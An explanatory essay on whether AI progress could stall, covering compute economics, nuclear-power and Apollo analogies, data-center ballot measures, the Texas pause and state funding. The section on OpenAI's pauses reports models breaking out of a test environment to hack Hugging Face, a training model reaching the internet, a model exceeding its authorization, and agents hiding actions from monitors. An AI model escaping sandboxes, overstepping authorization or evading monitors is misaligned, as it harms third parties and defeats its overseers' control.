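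It takes about 350 successive gains of 1% to make something 33 times faster. At 16 hours each, that is about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of full-time work for one person. Volunteers could continue a contest like this through even the worst bust. In Whitfill and colleagues' first equation, training 33 times as efficiently has the same effect as using 33 times the compute.

However, the contest works because the model is small enough for people to test many ideas using little compute, including the many that fail. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, and testing whether it does takes a large experiment. So the evidence weakens the claim that only compute matters, but it does not show that frontier research could do without compute.

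AI might also supply the extra research effort. METR had six AI models work on the speedrun, each with up to $10,000 to spend on computing, and they made only small contributions. This was a hard test, because people had already improved the starting version about 77 times. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples and does well with the low-hanging ones. People had already found most of the easy improvements to the speedrun before METR's models started.

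AI is doing much more inside the companies. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. A few years earlier, its staff were copying short snippets from chatbots. But as the study of software releases showed, much more code can produce only slightly more finished work. In 2025, METR's researchers expected substantial automation of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours, and the best models are now at or near that point.

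If investment fell, the outcome would depend on whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress on existing computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists including Tom Cunningham of METR, addresses that question. It defines a feedback loop as any case in which a system's output becomes one of its inputs, which has long happened in AI. Self-sustaining acceleration is a much stronger condition, because it requires AI to speed up its own progress without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. According to the paper, people often confuse the two, and some treat full automation of AI research as sufficient for self-sustaining acceleration.

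A fuller version of Whitfill and colleagues' second equation shows why full automation might not be enough. It includes research labor, L:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−α) × L^α)^λ

Here α is the weight of labor relative to experimental compute. Suppose AI does all the research, and more efficient methods let the same computers run more AI researchers, so that L rises in proportion to A. If experimental compute stays constant, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(αλ−β). Progress accelerates on its own only if αλ is greater than β, meaning that the help from extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

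This illustration uses λ = 1 and β = 0.8. If labor and compute matter equally, α is 0.5, and each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 19%, so progress slows even with AI doing all the research. If only labor matters, α is 1, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%. In the earlier forecast, α was zero, which ruled out self-sustaining acceleration from the start.

Developers have kept adding compute, so nobody has yet seen the loop run without more of it. Two of the paper's authors, writing in July for METR (2026), described the paper as part of an effort to learn whether to expect an acceleration. It would be rash either to count on the loop to offset a fall in investment or to rule that out.

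### What would survive a bust?

The United States lost the ability to fly to the Moon because that ability depended on thousands of people and organizations working together. NASA kept drawings of the Saturn V, but its contractors had closed the production lines and moved their workers to other jobs. Launching another would have required rebuilding the factories, training new crews and finding suppliers for parts that nobody made any more.

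Copying a working language model doesn't require a factory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors could sell the file to a company with the computers to run it, as creditors of bankrupt telecom companies sold their cables. They would have good reason to sell, because the model would be one of their most valuable assets.

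Users would not have to rely on such a sale if an open-weight model could do their work. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. A gap remained in September 2026, when Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 on Artificial Analysis' index for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Even if Xiaomi stopped making AI, nobody could recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

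Some models can run without a data center. Models are commonly compressed to half a byte per parameter, and at that size a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes and fits in the memory of a high-end gaming card. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the best models that run on one such card matched the frontier models of six to 12 months earlier. Small models may do better on tests than in real work, so the true gap could be wider. A compressed trillion-parameter model needs at least 500 gigabytes, which is too much for a home computer, but a medium-sized company could run it.

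The chips would age. With Wachter and Wachter's four-year life, the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, and replacing that takes $441 billion a year, more than the five companies spent on all capex in 2025. But a chip that loses value because a better one has come out still works. In a bust, new chips would probably arrive more slowly, and owners would keep the old ones longer. If the stock of compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old. Developers could also switch chips from training to answering customers' requests.

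Models also need maintenance. People keep finding ways to trick them into ignoring their rules, so someone has to maintain the safeguards, and nobody can do that for every downloaded copy. A model's knowledge also goes out of date, as Jason Gorman warned. Software can give a model current documents with each question, which works well for news or prices but is a poorer substitute for training when a whole field has changed. Operating a service still requires staff, though far fewer than research does.

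The research teams are the part of AI most like the Saturn V, because their expertise could be lost. If several leading developers dismissed their researchers, much of their knowledge of how to train very large models would scatter with them, since companies keep many of the details secret. The remaining users could run the last frontier model for years without being able to build its successor. Rebuilding the teams would take time, but less than NASA took to return to the Moon, because many researchers would still be working on smaller models and could study the last frontier model.

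Copying would protect AI in this way no matter who had paid for it. If a government had trained a language model and then canceled the program, anyone with a copy could still use it. Deep Blue had private funding but still disappeared from competition, because it depended on special chips that only IBM had. Paying customers give companies a reason to maintain the computers and the service, but a model can remain in use after its developer is gone because people can copy it.

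## Could politics or safety stop AI despite demand?

Nuclear power is a better guide than Apollo to what happens when a product still has buyers but voters, regulators or an accident get in the way. Apollo ended because its only funder had what it wanted. No one in the United States started building a commercial nuclear reactor between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, though millions of customers kept paying for electricity from existing reactors.

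### Why America stopped building reactors

American generating capacity grew about 8% a year in the 20 years to 1975, from 102 to 480 gigawatts, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. Utilities that expected this growth to continue had to double their capacity every nine years, and they ordered reactors well in advance because each took years to license and build. EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, counts 259 orders for commercial reactors over the industry's lifetime.

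Utilities later canceled a large share of them. Power Magazine (2018) counts more than 100 cancellations among some 230 projects that federal regulators had examined, nearly half of them after construction had begun. By 1983, owners had spent an estimated $10 billion, in 1982 dollars, on projects they scrapped, according to Power Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE*. The United States has canceled 172 gigawatts of nuclear capacity in total, more than its operating, retired and prospective capacity combined, according to Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023).

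The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted, set the nuclear industry back, but utilities had started to retreat earlier. In the second half of 1974, they deferred about half of all nuclear projects and canceled nine units. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* quotes a government report that attributed this to worsening finances and lower forecasts of demand. *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*, a list from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes five units in Texas, Alabama and New Jersey that their owners dropped between 1976 and 1978, before they had construction permits.

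The timing suggests that cost and weak demand began the decline. Coal was also cheap, and gas later became cheaper still. But there is also a case for blaming regulation, because licensing problems delayed many plants and delay is expensive. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 10% interest would have owed $1.6 billion after a five-year delay. At 5% interest, the same delay would have added less than half as much. It is hard to say how much of the extra cost came from licensing delays and how much from high interest rates, and the split probably differs from plant to plant.

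As a result, nuclear power in the United States plateaued. The country had commissioned more than 100 reactors by 1990, and those still supply nearly all of its nuclear electricity. Customers did not much care what produced their electricity, so utilities could meet new demand with other fuels.

By 2026 reactor construction had resumed on a small scale. Utilities started building four reactors in 2013, abandoned two of them in 2017, and finished the other two, in Georgia, in 2023 and 2024. AI has also brought nuclear power new customers. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner planned to restart.

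AI customers could likewise keep paying for the models they already use if new ones became slow and costly to build. But the utilities gave up on reactors when their demand forecasts were falling, whereas AI developers still can't get as much computing capacity as they want.

### Voters against data centers

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures about data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra review of large industrial projects. Other trackers count up to 47 measures.

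Some of the measures are severe. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard voted for outright bans by about three to one, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that a Kansas measure bars for ten years any data center that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can lift it. Other limits last only 180 days. The most common kind caps a data center's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. That is an eighth of the demand of the 200-megawatt campus in Van Nieuwerburgh's cost estimate, so the cap effectively bans large AI projects.

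These votes are weaker evidence of national opinion than the headlines implied. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 265,967 votes on the measures, or only about 6,000 per measure, with 77% for limits. Citizens' campaigns put more than half of the measures on the ballot, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), presumably in places where opposition was already strong. National polls also show opposition, but they are less lopsided. In a Pew survey cited in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), six in ten adults said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area. People worry mostly about electricity bills, water and noise, so they object to the building and may well use the AI that runs in it.

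Democrats who had campaigned partly on pausing data center construction won the elections for governor in Texas and Georgia, and Texas has about a quarter of the US capacity due to open by 2030, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of every data center waiting to join the grid and told regulators to connect no more until it was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reported that connection requests had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of them came from data centers. Regulators also knew little about the projects. Only 28 of the 377 data center firms they had asked about water and power use replied, according to Jacobs, in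 *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. When projects risked losing their connection if they didn't answer, 95% of them did.

Much of the 474 gigawatts was never likely to be built. In September ERCOT, the state's grid operator, put 204 projects totaling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 gigawatts from its first planning study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* argued on the day of the order that an audit that removes speculative requests could help developers with real projects, but it also warned that the state had published neither an end date nor a standard for passing.

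On 21 September Abbott also stopped environmental permits for data centers. The state was issuing them again by 16 November, and SpaceX soon had an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data center, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The pause on grid connections was apparently still in force at the end of November. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT planned to finish its audit by 10 December. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules. State lawmakers have already filed several bills, including some to end tax breaks for data centers.

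Even a complete halt to new computing capacity in Texas would probably only delay AI. Texas accounts for less than a quarter of the world's new capacity. If compute is growing 3.3-fold a year, losing a full quarter of one year's additions would put the industry about two months behind. If it lost a quarter every year, compute would double about every eight months instead of every seven. Growth would plateau only if opposition spread to most places with enough land and electricity. New York began a year-long halt in July, so the idea is spreading, but developers can still build in other states and abroad.

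Developers can also spend money to get around the limits. The Texas pause exempts data centers that generate their own electricity, and IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes on-site gas generators as the remaining workaround. Under a contract that Texas regulators proposed in November, a data center would pay the full cost of the equipment that connects it to the grid. This answers one common complaint, and a company that is short of capacity may consider that cost cheap. But spending has not won developers much goodwill. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to one, according to an opposition group that Mother Jones cites, and lost nearly everywhere.

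Investors may not mind some limits. Hof (2026), in *Midterm elections will put AI and data centers on trial*, reports that shares in many technology companies rose the day after the election, apparently because investors thought the companies would have to spend less. A day later, fears of a slowdown in AI wiped $2.5 trillion off technology shares. The initial rise makes some sense, because no hyperscaler wants to stop building while its rivals continue, but a limit on all of them would let each one save money without falling behind.

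### When OpenAI stopped itself

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI has since interrupted its own work several times.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking | Resumed after two weeks, in August |
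| Training of its most capable models | In September, a model in training reached the internet and contacted an outside chatbot | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not stay within its authorization as well as OpenAI wanted | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, on 17 November |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it to make successful behavior more likely. The model often needs tools such as a web browser for this training, so it can do real damage before its release. During the first pause, OpenAI moved this training into more isolated environments and expanded monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

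OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. Before it resumed training in October, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out. They found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. METR and Redwood Research also found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

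So far these interruptions have caused only delays. The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. The new safeguards may slow development more in the long run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Even if OpenAI monitored all its work, growth in compute at the recent pace would make up for the increase in about eight weeks. Training without the internet could be a greater handicap if models have to learn to use live websites, though developers can simulate many of them.

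Commercial pressure helped end the pauses, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to hold back GPT-6.1. A company that gives an AI agent access to its accounts does not want it to exceed its instructions, so fixing that fault made the next model easier to sell. Customers have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect others, such as Hugging Face, which was not an OpenAI customer when OpenAI's models attacked it.

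A long pause by one developer would be very expensive. If prices kept falling at their recent pace, a developer that stopped for a year would find rivals selling its best model's abilities for less than a fifth of the old price, and it would still have to pay for the chips and data centers it had ordered. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, gave another reason to continue, describing "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance and to prepare for similar systems from other developers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

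Since the security incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace development, Bloomberg reports. They were also competing for business customers, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before Anthropic's stock market debut. Both companies may sincerely prefer to slow down but not want to do so alone. An agreement among the leading developers could halt progress at the frontier for much longer than a pause by one company, but the more money a new model would make, the more tempting it would be to break the agreement.

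### What a binding law could do

A law could solve that problem by applying to every developer at once. Most of the 2026 measures restrict where companies can put data centers, but a model that runs in one state can serve customers in another. Restrictions on training or selling models would affect AI more directly.

If a government required approval before each release, it would delay the release by about as long as the review took. A six-month wait could cost a developer much of its premium if rivals abroad faced no such rule. If every developer had to wait, prices would fall more slowly and the damage would be smaller. A limit on training compute could cause a plateau, except for any progress from better methods. A retreat would require a law that stopped companies from selling a capability people already used. Most businesses would obey, though some people would keep using copies of open-weight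 models.

The ban on supersonic flight over the United States has lasted for more than 50 years, so a law can outlive the arguments for it. But few people had ever flown that fast, and hardly anyone lost a service they relied on. About a fifth of US firms already use AI, and many would probably join the developers in opposing a ban. Their opposition would grow as they came to depend on the models.

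Money doesn't guarantee political success. Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and data centers, spent $474 million on the midterms to support Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, according to Mother Jones. About $224 million of his spending went to elections in Texas, where both his preferred candidates lost, Slade and colleagues report.

Even so, a national moratorium on data centers looks unlikely soon. Slade and colleagues found that at least 47 winning candidates for Congress had campaigned for one, but Congress has 535 voting members. President Donald Trump strongly supports data centers and has said that communities that reject them will become "backwards and poor". If he vetoed a moratorium, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

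A serious accident could change this quickly. The World Nuclear Association, an industry group, says Three Mile Island exposed nobody to harmful radiation, but the accident still led to cancellations and years of public hostility. The attack on Hugging Face has had no comparable effect on sales, and OpenAI released Astra less than two months later. This may be partly because nuclear power was already in financial trouble before Three Mile Island. If an AI accident happened while customers were eager and investors confident, developers could afford new safeguards and would probably return to work after a delay. In a bust, the same accident might persuade investors to stop funding new models altogether.

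### Could the government take over the bill?

Governments can also keep a technology going when private investors lose interest. In their 2020 paper *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas asked when a country might try to reach AGI through a project like Apollo or the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They thought it would depend on how well researchers understood the remaining problems. In 1932 no amount of money could have produced an atomic bomb within three years, because nobody knew how to divide the work. By 1942 physicists could assign separate teams to enrich uranium, work the metals and design the explosives. Levin and Maas call the corresponding stage of AI research a "runway", when a government could greatly speed up progress by spending more.

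The Manhattan Project, like Apollo, took about 0.4% of GDP at its peak. Levin and Maas calculated that the same share of US GDP in 2020 would be about $80 billion a year, and judged that private companies could not afford a project on that scale. This was reasonable at the time, since no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. But Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet together now spend more than $160 billion on capital expenditure in a single quarter.

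Levin and Maas also argued that rich technology companies would invest far more if anyone could make a convincing case that AGI was close. The companies have since done so, but this shows only that they found the case convincing. Levin and Maas warned that a funder can start too early, as DARPA did with its Strategic Computing Initiative in the 1980s.

An Apollo-sized program would be too small to replace private AI funding today. At 0.4% of GDP, it would spend about $130 billion a year, around a sixth of what the four largest hyperscalers may spend on capex in 2026. That would more than cover OpenAI's operating costs, which ran at an annual rate of about $94 billion in the third quarter. The government could therefore keep one frontier developer going through a bust, but maintaining the whole expansion would take several times Apollo's share of GDP.

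Rivalry with China is the most likely reason for a government to turn away from openness and cooperation on AI. Levin and Maas thought that the first country with AGI might gain geopolitical dominance, and that governments could make this turn quite suddenly once they believed AGI was within reach. A race for AGI could also weaken safety measures, because each side would fear that pausing would let the other win.

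A government that paid for AI mainly to beat China might stop once it had won or China had dropped out. It would more dependably fund something it needed every year. Levin and Maas mention the F-35 fighter, which they expected to cost the United States about $16 billion a year over a 60-year life. The military keeps paying for the aircraft because it keeps flying them. If AI became as useful for defense, public money could support it for decades. But the government might keep the best models secret, in which case they could keep improving while the models available to ordinary customers did not.

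If the government took over AI's costs, the funding would also depend on politicians who can lose elections. The White House favors AI, but in November Ohio voters rejected a Trump-endorsed senator whose opponent had called him "the face of data centers". Apollo survived unfavorable polls for years, partly because NASA's contracts gave many communities a reason to support it. Critics of data centers say the facilities raise electricity bills and bring too few jobs.
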